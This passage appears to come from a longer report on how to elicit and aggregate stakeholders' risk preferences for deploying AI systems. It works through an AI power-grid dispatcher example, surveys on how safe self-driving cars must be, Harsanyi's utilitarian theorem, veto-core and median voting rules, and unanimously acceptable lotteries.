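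Willingness-to-pay questions ask how much money someone would give up for an improvement. A household that would pay $30 a year to cut the yearly chance of a regional blackout from two in 1,000 to one in 1,000 values avoiding a blackout at $30,000. Few households would pay that much to avoid a certain blackout, so it helps to ask about both. Analysts can also infer these amounts from choices between products. According to *The effects of risk preferences on consumers' reference-dependent choices for autonomous vehicles*, Chinese consumers buying a self-driving car would pay 28,880 yuan to be free of liability for crashes and 3,470 yuan to save one minute getting from the car to their destination. They therefore value being free of liability about as much as saving eight minutes on that part of the trip. An interviewer could ask respondents whether they accept that ratio. Richer people can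 pay more to avoid the same harm, so adding up payments gives them more say.

Paired comparisons are the easiest questions to answer, but turning the answers into utilities takes a strong assumption. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual one in AI research, Boltzmann rationality, under which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(*β* × *u*), where *u* is the option's expected utility and *β* measures how reliably people pick the better option. If 75% of respondents choose a year with a one-hour outage over a slightly cheaper year with a two-hour outage, the utilities differ by ln 3 / *β*, or about 1.1 / *β*. But everyone would surely prefer a one-town outage to a regional blackout, and from a unanimous answer we can infer only that the difference is large. An interviewer can avoid this problem by using gambles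 in the pairs instead of certain outcomes.

### Separating attitudes to risk from values

Two people can agree on how good and how likely every outcome is, yet choose differently. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) imagine Nate and Kate, who both value dinner at a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as dinner at a mediocre one. Both think they have a 50% chance of getting a table at the fashionable restaurant and are certain of getting a table at the mediocre one. Nate tries the fashionable restaurant, while Kate chooses the certain table.

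Suppose both value the better dinner at 10, the mediocre one at 4 and going hungry at 0. The gamble has an expected utility of 5, so someone who maximises expected utility would take it. Kate's choice fits a model called risk-weighted expected utility, which starts from the worst result and multiplies the possible gain by a function of its probability. If her function is *p*², a 50% chance of the better dinner is worth 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 to her, less than the 4 she assigns to the mediocre one.

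A standard gamble would overstate how much Kate values the mediocre dinner relative to the better one. Because she weighs a probability *p* as *p*², she is indifferent between the mediocre dinner and a chance *p* of the better one when *p*² × 10 = 4, at a probability of about 0.63. An analyst would therefore record the mediocre dinner as 63% as good as the better one, although she values it at 40%. To separate her values from her probability weighting, the analyst needs a measure of value that doesn't depend on that weighting, such as the trade-off method. If the trade-off method gave 0.4 and the standard gamble 0.63, the analyst could conclude that Kate treats a 63% chance as though it were 40%.

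Researchers often measure attitudes to risk with a multiple price list. In the version by Charles Holt and Susan Laury (2002), each of ten rows offers a choice between a safer gamble that pays $2.00 or $1.60 and a riskier one that pays $3.85 or $0.10. In both gambles, the chance of the higher prize rises from 10% in the first row to 100% in the last. Someone who cares only about the average payoff switches to the riskier gamble in the fifth row, and more cautious people switch later. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that hypothetical choices of this kind do not predict real ones and that different methods give inconsistent results. Sarmah and colleagues, who found little research on measuring people's tolerance for AI risk, suggest asking about trade-offs between accuracy and errors and fitting a standard utility function to the answers. The resulting estimate depends partly on which function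 the analyst picks.

Separating how bad a stakeholder thinks an outcome is from how much she dislikes risk matters when the decision rule adds its own penalty for uncertainty. The grid stakeholder's 0.999 may reflect how terrible she thinks a blackout is, how much she dislikes gambling, or both, so the rule may count her caution twice. Orthodox decision theorists would reply that Kate values the certainty of a table, and that her utilities should include this. That is consistent, but her utilities would then reflect the value she places on certainty as well as on the dinners.

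Someone also has to decide whose attitude to risk the system should follow. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish AI systems that act as a user's proxy, and so copy the user's attitude, from tools whose attitude the developer sets or limits. A grid dispatcher seems closer to a tool, since no single customer's willingness to take risks should determine how much reserve power the whole region has.

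### How answers go wrong

Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic (1971) showed that people's choices can contradict the prices they put on the same options. In one pair of bets, the safer bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the riskier one offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The two pay almost the same on average. Of 173 students given six such pairs, 127 put a higher price on the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. People seem to start from the size of the prize when they name a price, and to give more weight to the chance of winning when they choose. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott (1979) suspected that the effect came from poor incentives, but it persisted when they paid real money.

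Respondents' choices between outcomes can contradict the prices they put on them. An elicitor can reduce this problem by asking questions that resemble the decisions the rule will be used to make. If regulators will use the rule to decide whether to allow or refuse a system, choices are a better guide than prices. Asking for both and showing respondents any contradiction also helps, because some will recognise one of their answers as a slip. Those who stand by both answers have no single utility to record, and the analyst should report the range.

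Wording can also change which option people prefer. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1981) told respondents that a disease was expected to kill 600 people. In one group of 152, 72% preferred a programme that would save 200 people to one with a one-third chance of saving all 600. Another group of 155 read about the same programmes in terms of deaths, and only 22% preferred the first, under which 400 people would die, to the second, which offered a one-third chance that nobody would die.

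When asking about the power grid, an interviewer can describe "not deployed" as keeping the present reliability or as giving up cheaper power, and the wording may well change the answer. The usual remedy is to give each wording to half the respondents, then show everyone both and let them revise their answers. Any gap that remains between the two groups is a measure of how uncertain the respondents' utilities are.

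People struggle to tell very small probabilities apart, which matters more for AI risk than for most subjects because the thresholds are so small. Howard Kunreuther, Nathan Novemsky and Daniel Kahneman (2001) told different groups that the chance of a fatal accident at a chemical plant was one in 100,000, one in a million or one in ten million. The groups rated the danger about the same. People noticed the difference only when they had detailed comparisons with other risks. A stakeholder who says 0.999 might therefore just as easily have said 0.9999, which would cut the permitted chance of a blackout by a factor of ten.

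An interviewer can avoid asking about a one-in-a-thousand chance by using an outcome of intermediate severity. First, the stakeholder compares "not deployed" with a gamble between a working system and a one-town outage. With the utilities above, she is indifferent when the chance of the outage is 4.8%. Then she compares the one-town outage for certain with a gamble between "not deployed" and a regional blackout, and is indifferent when the chance of the blackout is 2%. Together these answers give utilities of about −20 for the outage and about −1,000 for the blackout, almost the same as before, but she never had to imagine a chance below 2%. Errors build up from one comparison to the next. If she had answered 6% and 2.5%, her threshold would have been about one in 630 instead of one in 1,000, which is still a much smaller error than confusing 0.999 with 0.9999.

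People sometimes form an answer only when someone asks the question. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec (2003) asked students whether they would buy various goods for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. For a cordless keyboard, the fifth of students with the lowest digits offered $16 on average, and the fifth with the highest offered $56. Yet nearly all the students offered more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball. Their ranking of the two goods was stable, even though the amounts they offered depended partly on an arbitrary number.

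This suggests relying more on how respondents compare outcomes than on any single figure. Interviewers can also vary the first number they mention, to see whether it affects what people say, and give them time and information before recording their answers. In research on the safety of automated vehicles for Britain's Department for Transport, Csuvar, Houghton and colleagues used deliberative methods, in which members of the public learn about an issue and discuss it before giving their views. Experience may also change people's answers. In a survey that InsideEVs reported in *How America feels about robotaxis*, 69% of women outside the areas that Waymo's driverless taxis serve worried more about the technology's safety than about harassment or assault by human drivers, compared with 56% of women inside those areas. The two groups may differ in other ways, but the gap is a reason to ask again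 after people have lived with a system.

### How safe people say machines must be

The most detailed surveys of acceptable machine risk concern self-driving cars. *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019) surveyed 499 people in China, a convenience sample of Tianjin residents according to *Insurance Journal* (2018). Half answered questions about human-driven cars and half about self-driving ones. Each question gave a frequency, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people, and respondents said whether they would never accept it, find it hard to accept, find it easy to accept or fully accept it. The researchers fitted a curve to each group's answers and compared the risks that the same share of each group would accept. They concluded that self-driving cars would have to be four to five times as safe as human drivers.

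Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, added 549 people in South Korea and compared them with the same Chinese sample. For fatal crashes the average ratio was 5.5 in South Korea and 4.7 in China. For injuries it was 4.0 and 2.4, respectively. They also compared the answers with actual death rates, here in deaths per million people per year:

| Country | Half would accept from human drivers | Half would accept from self-driving cars | Actual |
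|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 10 | 2.2 | 85 |
| China | 2.1 | 0.5 | 188 |

Applying these answers literally would mean banning human driving in both countries. People live with far more risk than they call acceptable because they want to travel, and the survey question doesn't mention that benefit. The figures are therefore a poor source of thresholds. The ratio between the figures for the two kinds of car is probably more reliable, since both groups answered the same question and it omitted the benefit for both.

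Even the ratio reflects beliefs as well as values. In a further experiment, Liu, Wang and Vincent asked 292 students at a Chinese university to imagine riding with a taxi driver or in a self-driving car, and told them in both cases that the driver or car was exactly as safe as the average human driver. The students accepted the risk of the self-driving car less readily, and lower trust in it explained this better than fear did. If respondents don't believe the stated risk, part of the safety margin they demand allows for errors in the estimate. A regulator who treats the margin as a preference and then adds another for doubtful estimates counts the same concern twice.

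*Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) reviews other explanations. Most people think they drive better than average, so a car that matches the average driver seems to them less safe than driving themselves. That belief about risk is often mistaken. People also feel more outrage when a machine causes harm than when a person does. This could be a genuine preference, and a list of outcomes could reflect it by including "killed by a self-driving car" and "killed by a human driver" as separate entries. A survey can't settle whether the law should value those deaths differently, because that is a moral question.

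Waymo's driverless cars may already meet some of these demands. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found 68% fewer crashes per mile than for human drivers in four American cities, which makes the cars about three times as safe. Streetsblog SF's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) gives a reduction of 81% for crashes with injuries. By that measure the cars are about five times as safe, which exceeds what respondents in either Asian country demanded for injuries. But the reduction in all crashes was only 35% in San Francisco, and the demand for cars four to five times as safe concerns deaths.

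Questions about AI in general are harder to interpret. The Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence covered 933 Australians in 2025. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, by survey co-author Noetel (2026), reports that 94% expect AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Noetel puts the risk of death at one in 30 million per flight and says the risk from AI is at least 4,000 times higher. But the forecasts he cites give a 2% to 12% chance of catastrophe by 2100, and comparing a risk over decades with a risk per flight requires deciding what counts as one "flight" of AI. Most respondents presumably knew only in general terms that flying is very safe.

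Two other survey questions come closer to a standard gamble. Half the respondents would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years. If they were maximising expected utility, a catastrophe is more than 99 times as bad for them as those benefits are good. Eighty percent would also support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. By the same reasoning, a catastrophe is at least 22 times as bad for them as the delay. Both ratios are lower limits, because we know only that people refused or agreed at the stated odds. Asking about 0.1% and 0.01% as well would have located the point at which they changed their minds, although answers are less trustworthy at odds that low.

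### What decisions reveal

What people say about road deaths differs from what they accept in practice, so it makes sense to study their decisions as well. In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, Laidlaw and Russell (2021) analyse inverse decision theory, which infers how someone weighs two kinds of mistake from a series of yes-or-no decisions. They found that we can learn more from difficult decisions than from easy ones. Nobody would quarantine a traveller with a negative result from a perfectly accurate test, so that decision doesn't help us learn how anyone weighs freedom against public health. If the traveller has some symptoms and no test result, the decision will depend on how people weigh the two.

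In the main example, an emergency room doctor decides whether to treat patients for a heart attack. Let *c* be the loss from treating someone who isn't having one, divided by the sum of that loss and the loss from failing to treat someone who is. The doctor does best to treat whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least *c*, so *c* is again the treatment threshold. An observer who knows each patient's probability can estimate *c* by finding where the decisions switch. If the doctor treats everyone above 12% and nobody below 10%, *c* lies between 10% and 12%. If every patient's probability were either 0 or 100%, any *c* would fit the doctor's decisions.

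Laidlaw and Russell prove that ln(2/*δ*) / (*d* × *ε*) decisions are enough to find the threshold *c* to within *ε*, with a probability of at least 1 − *δ*. Here *d* is the density of cases near the threshold, which is 1 if the probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. In that case, about 74 decisions are enough to find the threshold to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. They also show that no method can do much better. A grid operator looking for a threshold near 0.001 might want to be within 0.0001, which would take about 37,000 decisions, or about 370 if they all concerned risks spread evenly below 1%. For the same reason, the most useful interview questions are the ones the respondent finds hard.

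A grid operator could study when its dispatchers start an expensive reserve plant because they fear a shortage. The method assumes that the observer knows the probabilities and that the dispatchers minimise expected loss, which the Allais choices give some reason to doubt. It can tolerate certain errors, such as a hurried doctor looking only at blood pressure and heart rate. If the observer knows the doctor does this, the number of decisions needed stays about the same. If the observer has to work out which information the doctor used, the number grows with 1/*ε*² instead of 1/*ε*. Laidlaw and Russell also suggest comparing *c* across groups, for example to check whether a doctor treats insured and uninsured patients alike. A grid operator could use the same comparison to check whether its dispatchers protect cities more carefully than villages.

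The dispatchers' decisions reveal only their own losses, though. A dispatcher who fears an inquiry after a blackout and hears no complaints about the cost of reserves will be more cautious than the public might want. Comparing the threshold her decisions imply with the one stakeholders state is more informative than using either alone.

### Preferences as a stand-in for values

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to treating preferences as basic. They argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, and that recording only the preferences loses the reasons. A hospital director may give a blackout a high loss because patients would die, because the hospital has promised to stay open, or because she fears being sued. Her utilities would be the same in each case, but a change in liability law would justify revising them only if her reason was the fear of being sued. Some values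 may also be impossible to compare, contrary to the completeness axiom, but a single utility scale forces people to compare them anyway. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should instead follow normative standards suited to their social role, which the people affected would negotiate.

British law contains a role-based standard. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, which describes good driving and doesn't require eliciting anyone's utilities. However, Csuvar and colleagues note that people in the industry found the standard poorly understood and not clearly defined. The government's *Automated vehicles statement of safety principles consultation* (2026), published in June, sets out draft principles for deciding which vehicles to authorise. Officials who apply a role-based standard still have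 to decide how many extra minor collisions to accept in exchange for fewer deaths, and if nobody asks the public, they will use their own judgement.

The best reply is that, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* itself concedes, learning a single reward function can suit narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh their values against one another. Dispatching power is such a task for most of its outcomes, since people already trade reliability against cost when they decide how much spare capacity to pay for. The reply is weaker for outcomes that some stakeholders refuse to trade, such as cutting off a particular neighbourhood to protect the rest of the region. For these, the operator can record a range of utilities, or prohibit the outcome outright and accept that other outcomes will be worse as a result. Either way, it should record people's reasons along with the numbers, so that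 someone can later check whether the reasons still hold.

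## Combining the preferences of stakeholders who disagree

Even after careful interviews, the operator has many sets of utilities, which usually conflict. A factory owner may want AI dispatch because it makes power cheaper, while a patient who depends on a home dialysis machine thinks the saving isn't worth the risk. Because they share one grid, the operator has to combine their answers into a single decision.

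### Adding utilities

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that anyone who accepts three conditions must take the overall value of a lottery to be the sum of people's expected utilities, on suitably chosen scales. Greaves sets out the conditions in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. The first two are that each person's ranking of lotteries satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory, and that the overall ranking does too. The third is ex ante Pareto: if everyone finds one lottery at least as good as another, it is at least as good overall, and if someone also finds it strictly better, it is better overall.

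The argument is fairly simple, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain it with two people and some fruit. On the grid, suppose only the patient cares about a backup line and only the factory owner cares about a lower tariff. Compare two coin tosses:

- Heads brings both improvements and tails brings neither.
- Heads brings only the backup line and tails brings only the lower tariff.

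Each person has a 50% chance of getting what they want under either toss, so both are indifferent, and by ex ante Pareto the tosses are equally good overall. If having neither improvement is worth 0, the value of both together must equal the value of the line plus the value of the tariff. The overall value of the line must also follow the patient's utilities, since nobody else cares about it. The overall value is therefore

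*w*₁ × (patient's utility) + *w*₂ × (owner's utility).

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. As the examples of the hospital director and the man with his own generator showed, people's answers to gambles don't fix the unit of each person's utility scale, so someone has to decide how much one unit of the patient's utility counts against one unit of the owner's. Changing the unit of either scale can reverse a decision.

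Harsanyi thought people could make such comparisons. *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Harsanyi, 2008) gives the example of someone with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert who wonders which friend would enjoy it most. We often get these judgements wrong, especially about people from very different backgrounds, but he argued that this doesn't make them meaningless. He also pointed out that a sum requires us to compare only gains and losses. We need to know whether the patient would lose more from a blackout than the owner would gain from cheaper power, but not which of them is better off. Harsanyi thought such comparisons were easiest for life's ordinary pleasures and calamities, which presumably include power cuts.

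Economists have looked for a less subjective unit. In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, Caradonna and Raines (2026) count people's utilities as comparable if an extra unit of some common good, possibly an abstract one, always raises everyone's utility by one. A dollar off the bill would qualify if it were worth the same to each person whatever else happened. They show that three well-known methods differ only in their choice of unit. Harsanyi's method adds utilities as they stand. Relative utilitarianism rescales each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 before adding them. The Nash social welfare function multiplies people's gains over a very bad outcome, so changing one person's unit multiplies every option's score by the same factor and doesn't change the ranking. The three methods generally rank options differently, and Caradonna and Raines say that choosing between units requires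 further economic or ethical considerations. They don't claim that their units measure what people feel. Rescaling to 0 and 1, for instance, gives the man with the generator as much say as the patient.

Some critics reject Harsanyi's conditions. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that independence rules out a preference for fair lotteries. If two villages equally need the only spare generator, summing utilities makes a coin toss just as good as giving it to the first village, though many people would find the toss fairer. Greaves reports another objection, by Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont, that people have authority over their own tastes but not over facts. This matters less for the approach discussed here, because stakeholders supply only utilities and the operator can apply the same probabilities to all of them.

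A sum also allows many small gains to outweigh a few large losses. Suppose that cutting off one valley's power during shortages harms each of its 1,000 households by 50 units and benefits each of 100,000 other households by 1 unit. The benefits total 100,000 units and the harms 50,000, so maximising the sum favours the cut. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proposes a compromise that maximises the sum subject to limits on the harm to any individual or group. With a limit of 20 units per household, the valley would keep its power. But the operator still needs a common unit if it compares 20 units in one household with 20 in another.

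Anyone who states utilities can manipulate a sum by exaggerating. Fixing each person's scale at 0 and 1 limits this but doesn't prevent it. Consider three equally weighted stakeholders:

| | AI controls dispatch | AI advises staff | Not deployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Second | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Third | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Sum | 2 | 2.2 | 1 |

If the first stakeholder claims to value the advisory role at only 0.3, its total falls to 1.7 and she gets AI control, which she prefers. An outsider who has the utilities and weights can recompute the sum and see how much each person contributed to it, but can't tell from the calculation who exaggerated or what justifies the weights.

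### Collective consent

An operator can avoid needing a common unit by asking each person which options they find acceptable. Much of the recent work on this comes from "Aggregating Safety Preferences for AI Systems", a project led by Markus Brill and funded by ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The team wants to turn people's conflicting views on acceptable risk into specifications that a gatekeeper could apply.

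As part of this project, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) study what they call collective consent in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*. One example is deciding which dispatch actions an autonomous energy grid may take without human approval. Each person gives every option a utility, sets a cut-off, and approves the options at or above it. A rule then returns the set of permitted options, which may include all of them or none, and someone else later chooses from that set. The rules use only each person's ranking and approvals, so they don't require comparing utilities between people.

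The simplest rule is an approval threshold, which permits an option if at least a fixed share of people approve it. Dong and colleagues prove that threshold rules are the only ones that judge each option independently of the others, treat people alike, treat identical options alike, and never penalise an option for gaining an approval. But a threshold treats scattered, mild objections the same as objections from a small group that would suffer badly.

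Suppose ten stakeholders consider five measures for a power shortage: starting a diesel plant, lowering the voltage, paying factories to stop work, rotating short power cuts around the region, and cutting off one valley. Seven live outside the valley and approve all five. The other three live in the valley, approve the first four, and rank the valley cut last. The valley cut has 70% approval, so it passes a majority threshold.

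The Disapproval Veto Core gives minorities a veto in proportion to their size. It adapts an idea of the economist Hervé Moulin from the early 1980s. Let *s* be the size of a group and *n* the number of stakeholders. The group can block an option if every member disapproves of it and the share of all options that every member strictly prefers to it is greater than

1 − *s*/*n*.

The three valley residents all prefer four of the five measures, or 80%, to the valley cut. That is more than the 70% (1 − 3/10) they need to block it. If only two of the ten lived in the valley and the other eight approved the cut, the two would need more than 80%. Their share would be exactly 80%, so the cut would go ahead.

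This rule protects minorities but can permit an option that hardly anyone approves. Suppose five more people join the ten, and they approve only the diesel plant but rank the valley cut second. Eight of the fifteen now disapprove of the cut, but the rule no longer bans it. The three valley residents can't block it on their own, because the measures they prefer to it must have a combined share of more than 1 − 3/15, or 80%, and they have exactly 80%. All eight opponents together can't block it either. They need a share of more than 1 − 8/15, or about 47%, and the only measure they all prefer to the cut is the diesel plant, which has 20%.

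The Approval-Weighted Veto Core fixes this by replacing *n* with *a*, the number of people who approve the option, so that the group needs a share greater than

1 − *s*/*a*.

After the newcomers arrive, seven people still approve the valley cut, so the valley residents need more than 1 − 3/7, or about 57%, and their ban stands. With only two valley residents and eight approvers, the residents need more than 75% and can also block the cut. If opponents outnumber supporters, the required share is negative, so they can block the option regardless of the other options. The rule therefore permits only options that at least half of the stakeholders approve. Small groups gain little extra power. Among 100 people, a group of 10 can be sure of excluding about 11% of the options instead of 10%, while a group of 40 can exclude 67% instead of 40%.

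Dong and colleagues tested the rules on five sets of data:

- 319 cases in which people ranked four AI-generated answers to ethical questions and could flag any as unacceptable
- 600 synthetic elections
- nine surveys on real political elections
- 60 cases built from 301 people's priorities for allocating kidneys
- 60 cases built from 137 people's judgements about self-driving cars

The Disapproval Veto Core permitted at least one option with less than 50% approval in 52 of the 319 cases about AI answers, and in every political, kidney and self-driving case. The Approval-Weighted Veto Core never permitted such an option, and it permitted about as many options as a majority threshold did. The next table shows how often each rule permitted an option that a minority could have blocked with a veto proportional to its size. The average-utility rule permits an option if its average utility exceeds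 people's average cut-off, so it resembles adding up people's utilities.

| Rule | AI answers (319) | Synthetic (600) | Political (9) | Kidneys (60) | Self-driving cars (60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority threshold | 50 | 115 | 0 | 37 | 0 |
| Average utility | 12 | 3 | Not reported | 27 | 0 |
| Disapproval Veto Core | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Approval-Weighted Veto Core | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

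The zeros for the two veto cores follow from their definitions, but the other two rules overrode a minority in about half of the kidney cases and none of the self-driving ones. Because the frequency varies so much with the kind of decision, an operator would need data on its own stakeholders. People stated what they found acceptable in only two of the five sets, the AI answers and the political surveys. In the kidney and self-driving cases, the researchers inferred approval from people's utilities or judgements. Even where people stated their approvals, some gave a higher utility to an option they disapproved of than to one they approved of.

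Even when everyone approves of one option, both veto cores may also permit another to which someone objects. In 175 of the cases about AI answers, at least one answer had unanimous approval, and in at least 132 of these each of the four rules in the table also permitted answers without it. Dong and colleagues' remedy compares the options in pairs. In each comparison, an option gets a vote from everyone who approves only that option, and from everyone who disapproves of both but prefers it. Such majorities can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, a problem that *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment* (2024) mentions as a risk of combining human feedback naively. The rule therefore keeps every option that beats or ties each of the others, either directly or through a chain of wins or ties. Applied after the Approval-Weighted Veto Core, it leaves close to a single option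 in the kidney cases. That suits choosing one policy better than listing the measures a dispatcher might need in an emergency.

Dong and colleagues assume that people answer truthfully. Someone who dislikes an option only slightly can help a group block it by falsely ranking it last. With an approval threshold she has less reason to lie, because her answer about one option doesn't affect the others. She might still disapprove of an acceptable option to improve her favourite's chances in the later choice.

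Whoever draws up the list of options has extra power over the result. Suppose an official divides the valley cut into three versions with different starting times, and the valley residents find all three equally bad. The residents then prefer only four of the seven options (57%) to each version, which isn't enough to block it under either veto core, so all three versions pass. The Laplace rule has the same weakness when one state of the world is divided into several. An outsider should check the list for near-duplicates before anyone votes.

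For every option that a veto core rules out, the operator can name a group that blocked it. An outsider can confirm the exclusion by checking that everyone in the group disapproved of the option and counting the options they all preferred to it. In a small community, this may also reveal how individuals voted.

### A mixture that everyone accepts

Stakeholders may reject every option on the list but accept a mixture of them. Suppose option A scores 0.9 on safety and 0.4 on usefulness, and option B scores 0.5 and 0.9. One stakeholder judges only safety and requires at least 0.7, while another judges only usefulness and requires at least 0.6. Neither option satisfies both. If the operator uses A for a share *x* of the time and B for the rest, the averages are

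safety: 0.9*x* + 0.5(1 − *x*) = 0.5 + 0.4*x*

usefulness: 0.4*x* + 0.9(1 − *x*) = 0.9 − 0.5*x*.

Safety is at least 0.7 when *x* is at least 50%, and usefulness is at least 0.6 when *x* is at most 60%. Both stakeholders therefore accept any mixture that uses A between 50% and 60% of the time.

*Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026) shows how to find a mixture that everyone accepts without asking anyone for utilities. An analyst describes a mixture, and each person says only whether they accept it. The method assumes that people accept a mixture when its expected utility reaches their own minimum, which could be the utility they get from the system already in use.

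The analyst first proposes the mixture that uses the first option on the list as much as possible, which here means using A all the time. The safety stakeholder accepts and the usefulness stakeholder refuses. The analyst then repeatedly halves the range between a mixture the usefulness stakeholder accepts and one she refuses, and finds that she will tolerate A up to 60% of the time. The analyst next proposes using A 60% of the time, and the safety stakeholder accepts because that mixture's safety score is 0.74. The analyst never has to find the safety stakeholder's limit. If no mixture satisfies all the limits found so far, unanimity is impossible.

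With *n* stakeholders and *m* options, this takes at most a constant multiple of *n*² + *n* × *m* × log(1/*ε*) questions, where *ε* is the precision of people's utilities and minimums, such as 0.01. Precision has to be limited because two people's demands might overlap at a single exact mixture that no finite series of yes-or-no questions could locate.

When there are many more stakeholders than options, the analyst can do better by learning the limits of a small random sample, finding a mixture that suits the sample and putting it to everyone. People who object become more likely to enter the next sample. The expected number of questions is about

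*n* × *m* × log *n* + min(*n*, *m*³ × log *n*) × *m* × log(1/*ε*).

With three options and 10,000 stakeholders, *m*³ × log *n* is about 250. Ignoring constant factors, the analyst would need to learn the limits of hundreds of people instead of thousands. Everyone still has to answer some questions. Choo and colleagues prove that any method that always gives the right answer needs, in the worst case, at least about (*n* − *k*) + (*k* − 1) × log(1/*ε*) questions, where *k* is the smaller of *n* and *m*. Questioning everyone may be feasible for a panel of regulators and community representatives, but it is a lot to ask of every customer on a grid. If the analyst knows who is likely to object, asking those people first saves questions.

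An outsider can check a successful result by asking each person whether they accept the final mixture. A failure is also easy to trace, because the requirements of at most *m* stakeholders are always enough to prove that no mixture works. If the second stakeholder required a usefulness of 0.7 instead of 0.6, she would only accept mixtures that use A at most 40% of the time, while the safety stakeholder needs A at least 50% of the time. These two requirements prove the failure, even if a thousand other people would have agreed. The operator then knows whose concerns a new option has to meet.

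The method gives every stakeholder a veto, so anyone can stop a deployment by refusing everything. A stakeholder could also manipulate the result more subtly by overstating her minimum. If the safety stakeholder claimed to need 0.74, A would have to run at least 60% of the time, which is the most the other stakeholder will accept. If she claimed any more, there would be no agreement. The person who orders the options also has some influence. The procedure above ended at 60% because A came first, and it would have ended at 50% if B had come first. Choo and colleagues set strategic answers aside and leave unreliable ones to future work. Leaving out unreliable answers is a serious limitation because people often contradict themselves in interviews, and one mistaken "yes" sends the halving search into the wrong half of the range.

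Giving up unanimity makes the problem harder. Even if the analyst knows everyone's utilities and minimums, finding the mixture that the most people accept is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. A sequel, *Learning Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026), turns to minimising the total violation of people's minimums, which requires weighing one person's violation against another's.

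### Whether an acceptable average is enough

In the example, the system running at any given moment is unacceptable to one of the two stakeholders. A's usefulness is 0.4, below the 0.6 that one stakeholder requires, and B's safety is 0.5, below the 0.7 that the other requires. They accept the mixture only because they judge it by its average usefulness and safety.

Splitting use between two options makes sense when the operator repeats a decision many times and each mistake is small. Choo and colleagues mention sending 90% of traffic to a powerful but risky model and 10% to a more robust one. Over thousands of requests, people experience something close to the average. A regional blackout doesn't average out. If option A has a one-in-10,000 chance per year of causing one and option B a one-in-100 chance, running each half the time gives a chance of about one in 200 per year. The months of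 safe operation under A wouldn't reduce the damage from a blackout.

Expected utility theory can allow for this, provided the scores are utilities. A stakeholder with a threshold of one in 1,000 has already included the severity of a blackout in her utilities, so she would accept B for no more than about 9% of the time. B's usefulness affects that limit only if it changes her utilities. But Choo and colleagues also let people judge by a safety score, and a score of 0.5 on a safety test need not be halfway between 0 and 1 in anyone's preferences. Averaging such scores can make a small chance of disaster look like a modest drop in quality.

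A stakeholder who refuses any risk of a blackout rejects every mixture containing an option that carries one, so the procedure correctly shows that she can't agree. The danger is greater when people accept an average without realising what it contains. The operator can guard against this by checking every option against a separate limit on catastrophes before including it in a mixture, and by telling stakeholders the worst that could happen under each option.

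### Medians for numerical limits

When stakeholders only have to agree on a number, such as the highest tolerable yearly chance of a blackout, the operator can take the median of their answers. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) recommends median-based procedures for setting the thresholds an AI system must meet, because these procedures limit the influence of outliers and strategic voting.

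Suppose five stakeholders would accept yearly risks of one in 10,000, one in 2,000, one in 1,000, one in 500 and one in 100. The median is one in 1,000. The mean is about one in 370, mostly because of the last answer. If that person says one in 10 instead, the mean rises to about one in 48, while the median stays the same. If the median sets the limit, the person who wants one in 2,000 gains nothing by claiming to want one in a million, because her answer was already below the median. She could move the median only by giving an answer above it, which would raise the limit when she wants it lower. As long as people prefer limits closer to their own, no single stakeholder can gain by lying under this rule.

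Medians work well with the threshold rule. A person's threshold probability doesn't depend on the unit of her utilities, so the operator can compare thresholds across people without a common unit. With an odd number of stakeholders, using the median threshold also leads to the same decision as a majority vote. For example, if the estimated chance of a blackout is one in 1,500, three of the five people above would allow the system, and the operator would also allow it under the median threshold of one in 1,000. This holds only when there is a single kind of harm.

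The median gives a minority no protection. If the two most cautious people depended on medical equipment at home and set their limit at one in a million, the median would stay the same. The operator could instead use the second-strictest answer, which is one in 2,000 here and is just as hard for one person to manipulate. Whoever sets up the rule has to decide how strict it should be and whether some people's answers should count more than once. Bachmann and colleagues note that equal treatment may be wrong when a system affects some people far more than others, and argue that the weights should come from a democratic process, such as a deliberative council with expert advice.

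An outsider can check a median by sorting the answers, but it is harder to check whether the number measures the right thing. Whoever defines "blackout" can make any limit on blackouts stricter or looser. For example, counting only outages that last over an hour makes the limit looser. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that stakeholders also vote on which measures to use, but they know of no work on fair ways to choose the measures and the limits together.

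## Turning preferences into a risk score

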